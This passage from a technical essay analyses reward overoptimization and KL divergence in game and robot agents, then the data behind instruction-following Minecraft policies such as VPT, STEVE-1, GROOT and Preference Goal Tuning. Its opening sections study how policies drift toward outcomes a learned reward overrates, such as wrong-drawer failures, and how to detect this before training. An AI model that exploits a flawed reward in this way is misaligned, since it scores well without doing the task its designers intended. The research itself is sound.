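where π₀ is the starting policy and r the reward. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all the runs it competes with. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64 and all runs together 0.32, so both outcomes grew at the expense of the low-scoring failures. Under strong optimization only the very highest scores matter. In a restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy, one algorithm settled on the inputs with the highest scores. Wrong-drawer failures took over, and success fell in both runs.

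The same rule suggests a risk in tuning the Bleeding Edge base policy directly. If it takes the chosen jumppad in 15% of runs, takes another in 41%, and fails in 44%, then rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give an average of 0.36. The 0.5 reward for a wrong jumppad is above that average, so wrong jumppads would at first become more common. The fine-tuned agent fails in only about 10% of runs, so its average is about 0.6 and wrong jumppads become rarer from the start. If this is right, supervised fine-tuning speeds up reinforcement learning and also removes the easy failures that pull the average below the reward for a wrong jumppad.

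Before tuning, a designer can check whether the learned reward favors an unwanted outcome by letting the starting policy play a few hundred times, sorting the runs by outcome and comparing their average rewards. In nine robot studies, this check correctly predicted whether the unwanted outcome would become more common, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The check only covers outcomes the designer has thought of. Lighter optimization would not have solved the problem, because wrong-drawer failures under the Robometer reward grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint.

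### Why KL divergence is hard to use in games

To put a game agent on the language-model curve, one needs its KL divergence from the starting policy, and this depends heavily on the length of a run. The divergence of a whole run is a sum over its T time steps and over the separate choices within each step, of which Bleeding Edge has 16:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{run}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathrm{KL}_{t,j}$$

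Each term is an average over the situations the tuned agent gets into. A shift of 0.05 nats per step is tiny, about 0.003 nats for each button or joystick direction. It adds up to 5 nats over the 100 steps of a trip to a jumppad, and to 300 nats over the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute match. On the curve with the invented coefficients, 5 nats is just short of the peak, while 300 nats is far beyond the point where the policy becomes worse than it was before tuning.

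The coefficients α and β would be different for a ten-minute match, but no one knows how they change with the length of a run. Dividing the total divergence by the number of steps doesn't fully correct for length, because a single decision at a fork determines the result in some tasks, while every step counts in others. Tuning can also change the length of a run. An agent that learns to reach the jumppad sooner takes fewer steps, so its total divergence may shrink even as its behavior at each step moves further from the untuned agent's.

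Many of the 16 choices may be irrelevant as well. If tuning happens to make an agent press a useless button more often on its way to the jumppad, the KL divergence grows but the true score and predicted reward stay the same. Language models have this problem too, as Gao and colleagues point out, but a ten-minute match contains 96,000 choices in which such changes can accumulate.

A further difficulty is that the agent's actions determine which images the reward model receives next. A slightly different joystick position can take the agent around a corner, after which every image is different. The total KL divergence only loosely limits how much more often the agent can visit a rare place. With 5 nats, an agent can go from visiting a place in 1 run in 1,000 to visiting it in about 800 in 1,000. Whether this makes the reward model less accurate depends on what the place looks like, which KL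 divergence doesn't measure.

One alternative is to count the actions that the starting data do not support and penalize only those, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does for language models. According to the paper, a KL penalty may help only near the starting policy, whereas with the new method the true score kept rising for all three sizes of reward model. Play data would allow a similar count in games, but the count would have to depend on the situation, since walking forward is normal almost everywhere but not off the edge of an island. Another approach is to train several reward models instead of one, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). In a game, disagreement among them might also show when an agent has reached an unfamiliar situation.

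### An experiment that would measure the curve

The easiest test requires no further training. Jelley and colleagues recorded 1,400 test runs of the fine-tuned agent, about 350 from each spawn point. One could repeatedly draw n runs from the same spawn point, keep the one that a reward model scores highest, and check its true quality with the labeling rule. The best-of-n formula gives the exact KL divergence, up to about 4.9 nats, regardless of run length or the number of buttons. The weak reward models based on random projections would be the most interesting to test. However, the jumppad task leaves little room for improvement. If 30% of runs go left, ten runs include at least one that does 97% of the time, so selection with a good reward model would soon have nothing left to improve except speed.

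A proper test needs a task with a graded true score that has room to rise and fall. In a combat game, the score could be the damage an agent deals minus the damage it takes in one minute of fighting. Researchers would start with a behavior-cloned agent and use a program to label pairs of its runs according to the true score. They would train reward models on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 separate pairs and freeze them. They would then tune the agent against each reward model, without a KL penalty, until the true score had clearly fallen or the training budget ran out.

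Researchers would need fresh game runs at regular intervals during training to measure the true score, the predicted reward and the KL divergence, both in total and for each button and joystick direction. They could fit the formula to the first half of each training run and test whether it predicts the second half better than a quadratic curve or a sudden drop. Repeating the experiment with ten-second fights would show how α and β depend on the length of a game run.

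Two comparison groups would help explain any fall in the true score. An agent trained directly on the true score should not get worse, and if it does, the training itself is unstable. A second group, given fresh labels during training, would test the Atari explanation on a cloned policy. With five repetitions for each of the three reward models and 9,600 one-minute runs per repetition, the main experiment would take about 100 days on one copy of the game, or five days on twenty.

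## How much data does it take to make a Minecraft policy follow instructions?

Each tuned Bleeding Edge agent learned to go to one jumppad, and a designer would have had to repeat the tuning to send it to a different one. Someone using a language model can just type a different request. Two research groups have tried to make Minecraft policies accept instructions too, even though recorded play almost never includes them. We can count fairly exactly how much data this takes from their papers, but it is less clear how much of the result comes from pretraining.

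### A policy cloned from 70,000 hours of video

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the policy that teams in the BASALT competition later used. Online videos don't include a record of the player's actions, so the researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment of a video.

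Inferring a past action is much easier than predicting the next one, because the model can also use the frames that follow the action. If a block cracks and breaks, the player was presumably attacking it. On held-out recordings, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

Keyword searches turned up about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. A filter removed footage with logos or players' faces on the screen and footage from other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours, or five billion frames at 20 frames a second. The inverse dynamics model labeled the actions in all of it, and a policy with half a billion parameters was trained to copy them. Training the policy took nine days on 720 GPUs. The contractors could probably have played much less, because policies cloned from the inferred labels hardly improved once the inverse dynamics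 model was trained on 100 hours of recordings.

The resulting policy chops down trees, turns the logs into planks and now and then builds a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. Baker and colleagues then continued the cloning on two smaller datasets. Videos of players starting a new world, which were already part of the 70,000 hours, led to 5.5 times as much crafting but no new behaviors. Recordings of contractors building a house led to 59 times as much crafting, and the agent made wooden and stone tools for the first time. So more cloning on skilled play can make this policy more capable even without instructions. (Reinforcement learning on top of the cloned policy took it further still.)

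The VPT policy takes only past screen images as input, so users can't ask it for a particular task. A preliminary version that also received the videos' closed captions responded only weakly to text. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *GROOT-2* that an opening stretch of play is a poor substitute for a prompt because a few seconds of walking through a forest could come before almost anything, while an article's title or a question largely determines the text that follows.

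### How STEVE-1 gets instructions from ordinary play

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) turned VPT into an agent that takes a short text or video clip as its instruction. They had no large collection of gameplay paired with written instructions, so they derived the instructions from the gameplay itself.

The first step was to represent video and text goals in a common format. MineCLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts, converts either 16 frames of video or a piece of text into a vector, called an embedding. Its training brought the embeddings of matching clips and texts closer together and pushed mismatched ones apart. A clip of a player chopping wood should therefore get an embedding close to that of the words "chop a tree".

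The next step was hindsight relabeling, which treats whatever a player ended up doing as if it had been the instruction, so nobody has to know what the player intended. The procedure picks a random moment 15 to 200 time steps ahead, which is at most ten seconds. The MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames at that moment becomes the goal for all the steps leading up to it. The procedure then repeats from that moment until the end of the recording. If a player walks to a tree and breaks off a log six seconds later, those six seconds become a demonstration of how to break off a log.

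Lifshitz and colleagues fine-tuned VPT on the relabeled recordings with the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t, z_1, \ldots, z_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the player's action, $o_t$ the screen image and $z_t$ the goal embedding at that step. This is ordinary behavior cloning with one extra input.

The policy learned from embeddings of video, so typed instructions have to be converted first. A small separate network takes MineCLIP's embedding of the text and generates the embedding of a clip that would match it. A user can also skip this network and supply a video clip directly.

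Even after this training, the policy often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. The researchers borrowed a remedy from image generators called classifier-free guidance. During training, they left out the goal 10% of the time, so the network also learned to act without one. When the agent plays, the network computes a score for every action twice, once with the goal and once without, and the agent uses the combination

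$$s = (1+\lambda)\, s_{\text{goal}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{no goal}}$$

This exaggerates whatever difference the goal makes. Suppose the agent must choose between walking on and attacking a tree, and attacks with 12% probability when it has no goal. The goal "chop a tree" raises this only to 18%, a change of 0.5 in the difference between the two actions' scores. With λ = 6, the change becomes seven times as large, and the agent attacks with 82% probability.

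### What STEVE-1 used and what it could do

The table lists the data that went into STEVE-1 on top of the two pretrained networks.

| Purpose | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the policy | Contractors building houses or seeking a diamond pickaxe | 39 million frames, about 540 hours |
| Tuning the policy | Runs by several versions of VPT | 15 million frames, about 210 hours |
| Training the text translator | Clips that people labeled with an instruction | 2,000 pairs, 27 minutes of play |
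| Training the text translator | Pairs that MineCLIP matched automatically | 50,000 pairs |

To make the automatic pairs, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 8,000 more instructions, bringing the total to 10,000, and used MineCLIP to find the five clips closest to each one. The often-quoted cost of $60 covers renting eight GPUs for 12 hours at May 2023 prices. It doesn't include the contractors' wages or the training of VPT and MineCLIP.

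With a suitable text instruction, the agent collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without one, and it traveled 4.3 times as far. It also clearly outperformed the caption version of VPT, even though that version had twice as long to play. Longer wording helped a lot, which resembles the prompting of language models. The agent collected 9.2 blocks on average with the instruction "get dirt" and 26.7 with a string of five phrases that had much the same meaning.

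Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 tasks from the early part of the game. Eleven are simple, such as digging, swimming, looking at the sky or opening the inventory. The other two are building a tower and crafting planks, and the agent almost always failed them when given only the final goal. When it was first told to collect the material, it succeeded 50% of the time with the tower and 70% with the planks. "Robustly" is too strong a word for those rates, and most instructions were tested only ten times. The agent could not do longer tasks such as building a house or finding a diamond.

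### Do the ablations support the superficial alignment hypothesis?

Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that most of STEVE-1's abilities came from pretraining, because tuning added only about 1% to the compute. To test this, they trained the same network on the same recordings from random weights. It learned to collect dirt fairly well, but it couldn't find and chop down trees, which all the pretrained versions could. The recordings must have included many examples of this, since players need wood for houses and tools, so 750 hours of play were not enough to learn the skill without pretraining. As with collecting dirt, a network without pretraining learned most of an easy task in Bleeding Edge.

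The comparison with VPT also fits the hypothesis. VPT must have collected some dirt for STEVE-1 to have collected 75 times as much. The same is true of wood and seeds, so in these tests tuning made existing behaviors more frequent and did not have to create them.

But the tuning data could also have improved the agent's skills. Training on house-building recordings, without any goals, had already taught VPT to make stone tools. STEVE-1's tuning data included recordings of the same kind, as well as runs by VPT agents trained with reinforcement learning. The STEVE-1 paper doesn't report an agent that continued ordinary cloning on the same 750 hours, which would have separated the effect of the goals from that of extra training.

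Guidance provides better evidence of selection. The agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood with guidance as without it (λ = 0). Guidance doesn't change the network's weights, so the policy must already have been able to collect this much. Performance was best when λ was between 5 and 7 and fell at higher values.

The need for such strong guidance counts against the idea that a little tuning is enough. After 750 hours, the policy still responded only faintly to its goals, probably because the goal adds little information in most of the recordings. Breaking off one log takes about 60 consecutive attack steps, and once a player has started hitting the tree, the last few images already predict the next action. The goal matters only when a player could plausibly choose different actions, which is a small part of the data.

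The effect of more training varied by task. Travel distance and seed collection stopped improving after about 20 million frames, or 280 hours of play. Wood and dirt collection stayed flat up to 60 million frames and then rose quickly. In LIMA, by contrast, 1,000 examples were enough for a good assistant. The Minecraft figures count every frame the network processed, including repeats, and the whole dataset had only 54 million frames, so the late improvement began at about the time the network started seeing the same play again. The experiment can't show whether many passes over a much smaller dataset would have worked as well.

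The evidence for the small-data prediction is strongest for language. When the researchers trained the text translator on only the 2,000 hand-labeled pairs, the agent did worse at collecting dirt and seeds but slightly better at collecting wood and traveling, so the 50,000 automatic pairs were apparently not essential. In another test, the researchers removed every instruction containing "dig" or "dirt", about a tenth of the total, and the agent could still dig and collect dirt on request.

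The 2,000 labels were enough because a second pretrained network, MineCLIP, had already learned to connect words such as "dirt" with images from a large and varied collection of captioned videos. The translator only had to learn how text embeddings differ from video embeddings. A game without a counterpart to MineCLIP would need either far more labels or a different kind of instruction.

### GROOT and instructions by example

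In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use neither text nor MineCLIP. They instruct the agent with a reference clip, about six seconds of someone doing the task. They object that STEVE-1's goals, which are 16 frames or less than a second of play, mostly show an outcome, such as a finished house, rather than how to achieve it.

Two networks learn together. An encoder watches a clip and compresses it into a goal vector g, and a policy has to reproduce the player's actions from the screen images and g. Without some limit, the encoder could simply list the player's movements in g, which would be useless anywhere else. The loss therefore has a second term:

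$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t, g) \; + \; 0.01\, \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(g \mid \text{whole clip}) \,\|\, p(g \mid \text{clip up to } t)\big)$$

Here the KL divergence compares two probability distributions over goals, not two policies. It is large when the whole clip reveals much more about the goal than the part up to t. Suppose a player with an axe stands in front of a tree and may either chop it or walk past. The goal vector has to record which happened, because that helps predict the actions, but the penalty discourages recording every turn of the camera. With the penalty, the agent collected 1.5 times as much wood and twice as much seagrass.

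Training GROOT requires the player's actions but no written labels. It was trained on the contractor recordings, which include those actions. For ordinary videos, an inverse dynamics model would first have to infer them. The paper gives the size of the dataset as about 2,000 hours and also as 1.6 billion frames, which can't both be right at 20 frames a second. The later GROOT-2 paper gives 160 million frames, which fits the number of hours. Apart from a pretrained image-processing component, GROOT was trained from scratch, without the VPT policy.

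Cai and colleagues compared GROOT with STEVE-1 on Minecraft SkillForge, a set of 30 tasks they designed, including collecting wood, sleeping in a bed and building a snow golem. People who knew the game made 1,500 comparisons, each time watching two 30-second videos and picking the better attempt. On the Elo scale used in chess, GROOT rated 150 points above the best version of STEVE-1, so it would win about 70% of the comparisons between them. Human players rated well above both.

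GROOT's advantage was greatest in building and using tools, where the procedure matters, while STEVE-1 did better at crafting. In a separate test, both agents got a diamond pickaxe and instructions to dig down and then sideways. GROOT found diamonds in four of 25 runs (16%) and STEVE-1 in none. The difference is small, but the videos showed that STEVE-1 failed because it could not stay at the right depth and got stuck in the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world.

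This result complicates the case for pretraining, because GROOT, which started almost from scratch on 2,000 hours of play, beat STEVE-1, which had trained on 70,000 hours before its tuning. But the two agents differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the question. GROOT took larger screen images as input, trained on more than twice as much contractor play, and received eight times as many frames of instruction. In STEVE-1's ablation, where only the starting weights changed, pretraining made a clear difference.

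GROOT also needed much weaker guidance than STEVE-1 (λ of about 1.5 versus about 6.5). Cai and colleagues suspect this is because VPT learned to act without goals. If they are right, pretraining without a goal input gives an agent skills but also a habit of acting regardless of instructions, which tuning then has to overcome.

### GROOT-2 and partly labeled play

GROOT was sensitive to the choice of reference clip. In the GROOT-2 paper, Cai and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what the goal vector should contain. If a clip shows a player walking forward and mining a diamond, an encoder that records mainly the movements may make the agent walk forward into lava. But if the penalty on the goal vector is too strong, the vector contains nothing useful and the policy ignores it.

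They solved this by labeling part of the data. A second encoder turns each text label into a goal vector, and the policy must also reproduce the actions from that vector. An extra loss term makes the text's vector likely given the matching video. The policy learns a broad range of behavior from the unlabeled play, and the labels show which aspects of a clip matter to people. In Minecraft, about 35% of the 160 million frames had labels. If the labeled frames made up the same share of the playing time, they would cover nearly 800 hours.

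The evaluation extended SkillForge to 100 tasks in eight groups, with 30 runs per task. The table gives the average success rate across all tasks, calculated from the group results.

| Policy | Instruction | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | None | 11% |
| STEVE-1 | Text | 17% |
| STEVE-1 | Clip | 18% |
| GROOT | Clip | 30% |
| GROOT-2 | Text | 40% |
| GROOT-2 | Clip | 43% |

On this wider set of tasks, STEVE-1 was only a little better than VPT, which received no instructions. It did worse at hunting, scoring 9% with text instructions compared with VPT's 20%. STEVE-1's success on 12 of 13 tasks evidently depended on choosing tasks that suit short goals. But the new tasks came from the team behind GROOT and may favor that team's agents for similar reasons.

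With video clips as instructions, GROOT-2 improved on GROOT most in riding, hunting and fighting, by 19 to 25 percentage points. When hunting, GROOT tended to repeat the attack movement, whereas GROOT-2 followed the animal. GROOT-2's performance on five Minecraft tasks also rose as the researchers trained it on more of the unlabeled play (0%, 25%, 50% and 100%). Two of those tasks, climbing a mountain and opening a chest, had no text labels in the training data.

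The best evidence on how many labels are needed comes from a paper on a simulated robot that pushes blocks around a table. The experiment kept the amount of play data fixed and varied only the share with text labels. Success at following text rose from 10% with no labels to 65% with a quarter of the recordings labeled and 82% with half labeled, then barely changed with more. Labeling a quarter of the recordings produced most of the gain, but a quarter of a very large dataset is still a lot of labels, and the paper gives no result for a few hundred.

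### How these amounts compare with LIMA

The table below compares the Minecraft policies with the smaller experiments. "Goal training" means the data that taught a policy to respond to instructions or, in Bleeding Edge, to go to a jumppad reliably.

| System | Earlier pretraining | Goal training | Written labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | A large body of text | About 750,000 tokens | 1,000 prompts with answers |
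| Bleeding Edge fine-tuning | 9,875 hours of play | 50 minutes | None |
| STEVE-1 | 70,000 hours of play, plus MineCLIP | 750 hours | 2,000 by hand, 50,000 automatic |
| GROOT | Image component only | About 2,000 hours | None |
| GROOT-2 | No cloned policy reported | About 2,200 hours | On about 35% of the play |

STEVE-1's tuning data amount to about 1% of VPT's pretraining data. That is small by the usual standards of machine learning, but the Bleeding Edge agent needed only 1/12,000 of its pretraining data. Goals in STEVE-1 change every 107 steps on average, so one pass through the recordings contains about 500,000 short demonstrations with a goal attached, 500 times the number of examples in LIMA. Producing this many took little effort because nobody had to write them.

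The comparison is a little unfair to the game agents, because LIMA's tuning had less to do. A language model receives requests as text, the same form as its pretraining data, which already includes many questions followed by answers. VPT had no goal input, so STEVE-1's tuning had to add one and teach the policy what thousands of different embeddings mean, as well as choose among behaviors. The Bleeding Edge agent learned a fixed preference, so it didn't need a goal input.

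A fairer test would start from a policy that received goals throughout pretraining, as GROOT did, and then tune it on one, ten or 100 hours of play for a new group of tasks. Adjusting only the goal vector and leaving the network's weights fixed may also take less training.

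## Can about a hundred ranked attempts improve a Minecraft policy whose weights are frozen?

GROOT and STEVE-1 both convert an instruction into a vector that guides the agent. The vector produced from a given clip or sentence may not be the one that makes the agent do the task best. For example, the amount of wood GROOT collects varies a lot with the reference clip, and people have had to find good clips by trial and error. In *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) searched for a better vector through training while keeping all the policy's weights frozen. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Preference Goal Tuning*, which is also the method's name.

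If tuning mostly selects among abilities a policy already has, changing only the policy's goal should achieve much of what changing its weights does. The researchers tried both on the same tasks, so their comparison is one of the more direct tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis in a game.

### From a prompt to a better goal

The policy's own encoder first turns an ordinary prompt into a latent goal of 512 numbers. The policy then attempts the task many times with this goal. The game's reward ranks the attempts, though a person can rank them instead, and the researchers keep the best and the worst. They pair good attempts with bad ones at random. Training adjusts only the 512 numbers to make the good attempts more likely and the bad ones less likely.

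The method adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. DPO builds on the formula that Luo and colleagues used to explain their robot results, which describes the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving that formula for a run's reward gives β times the logarithm of the run's new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a policy can learn directly from comparisons, without a reward model.

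The probability of a whole run also depends on how the game responds to each action. But the game responds in the same way whatever goal the policy has, so this part cancels too. For each pair, the loss is

$$L(g) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g)}{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g_{\text{ref}})} - \log\frac{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g)}{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g_{\text{ref}})}\right]\right)$$

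The labels w and l mark the better and worse attempts, $a_t$ is the action at step t, and $s_t$ is the situation when the agent took it. The goal vector being trained is g, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the goal from the original prompt. The function σ turns a score difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first fraction compares how likely the policy is to repeat an action from the better attempt under g and under $g_{\text{ref}}$, and the second does the same for the worse attempt.

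Before training, the two goals are identical, so every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose a new goal multiplies the good attempt's probability by 2.7 and divides the bad one's by 2.7. The sum is then 2, and with β = 0.6, the value the researchers used, the loss falls to 0.26. Over an attempt of 128 steps, this requires changing the logarithm of each action's probability by less than 0.01 on average.

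The derivation assumes that some goal vector makes the policy behave exactly like the best possible one. Feeding 512 numbers into a fixed network probably can't do this, so in practice training finds the best goal the network can respond to.

The new goal can then be the starting point for another round of attempts and training. Zhao and colleagues report continued improvement for up to three rounds. For wood collection, they started from five different prompts, and after several rounds the policy collected more wood with each of the five resulting goals than with the best clip people had selected. They don't describe a decline in later rounds, but this is weak evidence against overoptimization, because each round used new attempts labeled by the game's own reward.

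### How many attempts did it take?

"About a hundred" is a loose figure. The project page for *Preference Goal Tuning* gives about 100 attempts per batch. The 2024 text mentions about 300 in one place, and its appendix lists 500, of which the researchers kept the best 150 and the worst 150. The revised version's appendix lists 180 good and 180 bad attempts for each Minecraft task. At 30 seconds each, those 360 attempts would take three hours of game time, and a second or third round would add to that.

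Still, this is very little data compared with the hundreds of hours used to tune STEVE-1, and nobody had to demonstrate anything. Each attempt provides the agent's own sequence of actions and a label of good or bad.

When successes were rare, probably much less of the data was useful. GROOT initially succeeded at a task with flint in 1.2% of attempts, so a batch of 500 would contain about six successes. Most of the 150 "best" attempts would then have been failures, no better than the other failures unless the reward distinguished between them. The public code for *Preference Goal Tuning* avoids this problem by pairing only attempts with different rewards. The new goal raised the success rate to 7.4%, and it may have needed only a handful of good examples.

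### What the averages hide

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nearly all from Minecraft SkillForge. They evaluated agents in "familiar" settings, the three scenarios per task where the agent had made its training attempts, and in "changed" settings, which kept the task but altered the starting place, the surrounding landscape, the agent's tool or the position of an object. Each original agent played 1,000 evaluation runs and each tuned agent 500.

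The average relative gain was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1 in familiar settings, and 73.8% and 36.9%, respectively, in changed settings. A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting value, so tasks at which the agent almost always failed at first can dominate the average. The table shows this with success rates, in percent, for some of the tasks in familiar settings.

| Task | GROOT, before and after | Relative gain | STEVE-1, before and after | Relative gain |
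|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 1.2 → 7.4 | 517% | 73.6 → 76.6 | 4% |
| Seagrass | 20.2 → 20.8 | 3% | 4.2 → 21.8 | 419% |
| Pumpkin | 48.3 → 57.8 | 20% | 1.3 → 6.2 | 377% |
| Dirt | 27.0 → 62.8 | 133% | 16.3 → 36.4 | 123% |
| Obsidian | 42.0 → 57.2 | 36% | 0.4 → 0.7 | 75% |
| Hunting | 31.2 → 39.8 | 28% | 2.9 → 1.0 | −66% |
| Enchanting | 15.0 → 18.4 | 23% | 0 → 0 | undefined |
| Combat | 31.7 → 36.6 | 15% | 0 → 0 | undefined |
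| Mean, all tasks | | 72.0% | | 81.6% (15 tasks) |
| Median, all tasks | | 34.0% | | 30.1% (15 tasks) |

The flint task accounts for 30 of the 72 percentage points in GROOT's average gain, which would fall to 44% without it. Similarly, STEVE-1's average would fall to 33% without the seagrass and pumpkin tasks. The median gain, which extreme values hardly affect, is 34.0% for GROOT and 30.1% for STEVE-1.

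STEVE-1's average also leaves out enchanting and combat. The agent never succeeded at either, before or after tuning, so the relative gain is undefined. Counting each as no gain would make the mean 72% and the median 24%.

Three tasks, including wood collection, use a reward value instead of a success rate. On the other 14, GROOT's average success rate in familiar settings rose from 27% to 37% and STEVE-1's from 20% to 26%. These gains are solid but modest. Some of the smaller gains on individual tasks may be chance, since two success rates near 30%, one measured over 1,000 runs and the other over 500, must differ by about five percentage points to be reliably distinguishable. STEVE-1's 75% relative gain on obsidian means almost nothing, because the agent still failed more than 99% of the time.

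The same arithmetic explains most of the apparent drop in STEVE-1's gains, from 81.6% in familiar settings to 36.9% in changed ones. Seagrass was much easier to collect in the changed setting, so the agent started with a success rate of 41.4% instead of 4.2% and could not have quadrupled it. STEVE-1's median gain was slightly higher in changed settings, at 33%, and its average success rate rose by about seven percentage points, compared with six in familiar settings. GROOT's median gain fell from 34% to about 20%, although its mean hardly changed. So the new goals transferred well to changed settings, particularly for STEVE-1.

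The choice of tasks probably also made the method look more effective than it is. Zhao and colleagues excluded SkillForge tasks with a success rate of zero, tasks that were already easy, and tasks for which the game gave no direct reward. The last exclusion removed all the building tasks. The gain on an arbitrary Minecraft request could be smaller.

### Copying only the good attempts

A simpler way to use ranked attempts is to clone the good ones and ignore the rest, as preference fine-tuning did in Bleeding Edge. Zhao and colleagues tried this on four tasks with GROOT. They gave cloning twice as many good attempts so that both methods had the same amount of data.

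Training only the goal vector by cloning lowered performance on three of the four tasks. The success rate for obsidian fell from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas training the vector on pairs of good and bad attempts raised it to 57.2%. With cloning, performance fell slightly on pumpkins and mine exploration and rose slightly on wood collection. Cloning with all the weights free did no better and lowered the obsidian rate to 15.0%, so the problem lies in cloning itself and not in the small number of trainable values.

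Zhao and colleagues argue that cloning gives the policy no information about which behaviors to avoid. A good and a bad attempt by the same agent share most of their actions, such as walking and looking around. Cloning trains the policy to predict all the actions in the good attempts, including those that have nothing to do with success. In the paired loss, a change that makes an action equally more likely in both attempts cancels out, so training concentrates on the differences between them.

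The extra attempts used for cloning may also have been worse. Only about 210 of the 500 attempts listed in the 2024 text would have succeeded at the obsidian task, so if the researchers drew 300 from that batch, about 90 of them must have failed.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the collapse on obsidian. An agent that clones an unselected sample of its own play should stay about as good as before, and this sample was better than average. According to the paper, mining obsidian requires the agent to pursue one goal over many steps, so small errors introduced by training could be unusually harmful. A comparison of two other methods also suggests that cloning hurts on this task. SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO that combines the contrast between attempts with a cloning-like term, lowered the obsidian rate to 34.4%, while IPO, which has no such term, raised it to 50.4%.

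Cloning had helped in Bleeding Edge, where the best fifth of the runs went mostly to one jumppad and the others mostly went elsewhere. The agent could therefore learn what to copy from the good runs alone. Cloning seems to work better when good and bad attempts head for different places than when they differ in how well the agent does the same task.

### One vector or all the weights?

The researchers also used the same pairs to train all of GROOT's weights and to test three methods that change only a small part of the network. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output. VeRA resembles LoRA, but its matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how strongly their parts are applied. The table shows results in familiar settings first, then in changed ones. Scores for wood and mine exploration are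 rewards, and scores for the other tasks are success rates in percent.

| Task | Before tuning | Goal vector | VeRA | BitFit | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained values | none | 512 | 15,000 | 80,000 | 393,000 | 86 million |
| Wood | 3.14 / 3.88 | 3.62 / 4.22 | 3.39 / 4.16 | 3.55 / 3.91 | 3.47 / 4.09 | 3.46 / 4.04 |
| Mine exploration | 4.91 / 3.90 | 6.58 / 5.38 | 5.76 / 4.67 | 5.37 / 4.42 | 6.52 / 5.17 | 6.00 / 4.77 |
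| Stonecutter | 31.0 / 20.0 | 44.6 / 23.4 | 52.2 / 18.8 | 48.6 / 18.0 | 49.4 / 19.8 | 62.2 / 21.2 |
| Hunting | 31.2 / 20.8 | 39.8 / 21.6 | 42.0 / 27.4 | 40.8 / 25.2 | 39.8 / 24.6 | 39.8 / 21.0 |
| Pumpkin | 48.3 / 16.6 | 57.8 / 25.8 | 52.8 / 22.4 | 56.2 / 20.8 | 50.4 / 19.6 | 58.4 / 22.2 |
| Obsidian | 42.0 / 4.2 | 57.2 / 8.2 | 57.8 / 2.6 | 55.8 / 6.2 | 71.2 / 10.6 | 62.2 / 6.0 |

In familiar settings, training all the weights did better than tuning only the goal vector on three tasks, worse on two, and equally well on hunting. Tuning the vector achieved about three quarters of the gain from training all the weights on obsidian and nearly all of it on pumpkins, but less than half on crafting a stonecutter. In changed settings, tuning the vector did better on all six tasks, by 13.4% on average according to the abstract of *Preference Goal Tuning*. No single gap is large, but all six would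 be unlikely to favor the vector by chance.

Zhao and colleagues think that training all the weights on so few attempts makes the network memorize its surroundings. The clearest example is the stonecutter task, where full tuning doubled the success rate when the agent started with the stonecutter in its hand, but raised it by only 1.2 percentage points when the stonecutter was placed in front of the agent. The goal vector's gain also shrank, from 13.6 points to 3.4, so a tuned goal can also be partly specific to the training scenarios.

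No method was best everywhere. LoRA led on obsidian and VeRA on hunting in both kinds of setting, so it is hard to argue that the goal vector is always the right thing to tune. Still, the goal vector did well despite having 30 to 770 times fewer trained values than these methods.

Full tuning may be weak more because the data is narrow than because the weights change. A network with all its weights trained on six tasks together beat the separate goal vectors on three of the six in changed settings and lost on the other three. In hunting, it succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the vector. The combined network had seen more scenarios, which would make memorizing any one of them less useful.

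Separate vectors also can't overwrite each other, which the paper presents as protection against forgetting earlier tasks. But its tests found little forgetting. The researchers trained all the weights on four tasks in turn, without any safeguard. In changed settings, success at obsidian was 6.0% right after training on it and 6.8% after the other three tasks. Success at pumpkins fell from 23.6% to 20.4%. The goal vector did much better at making a crafting table, succeeding 18.4% of the time, but full tuning had reached only 5.2% right after training on that task, so the gap came from learning rather than forgetting.

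### How superficial is a change of goal?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide a way to measure the size of the change. At 32 bits per number, the goal vector takes up 16,384 bits, or two kilobytes, while the policy's weights take up about 344 megabytes. Two kilobytes is similar to what they found for language models, which a few kilobytes were often enough to adapt.

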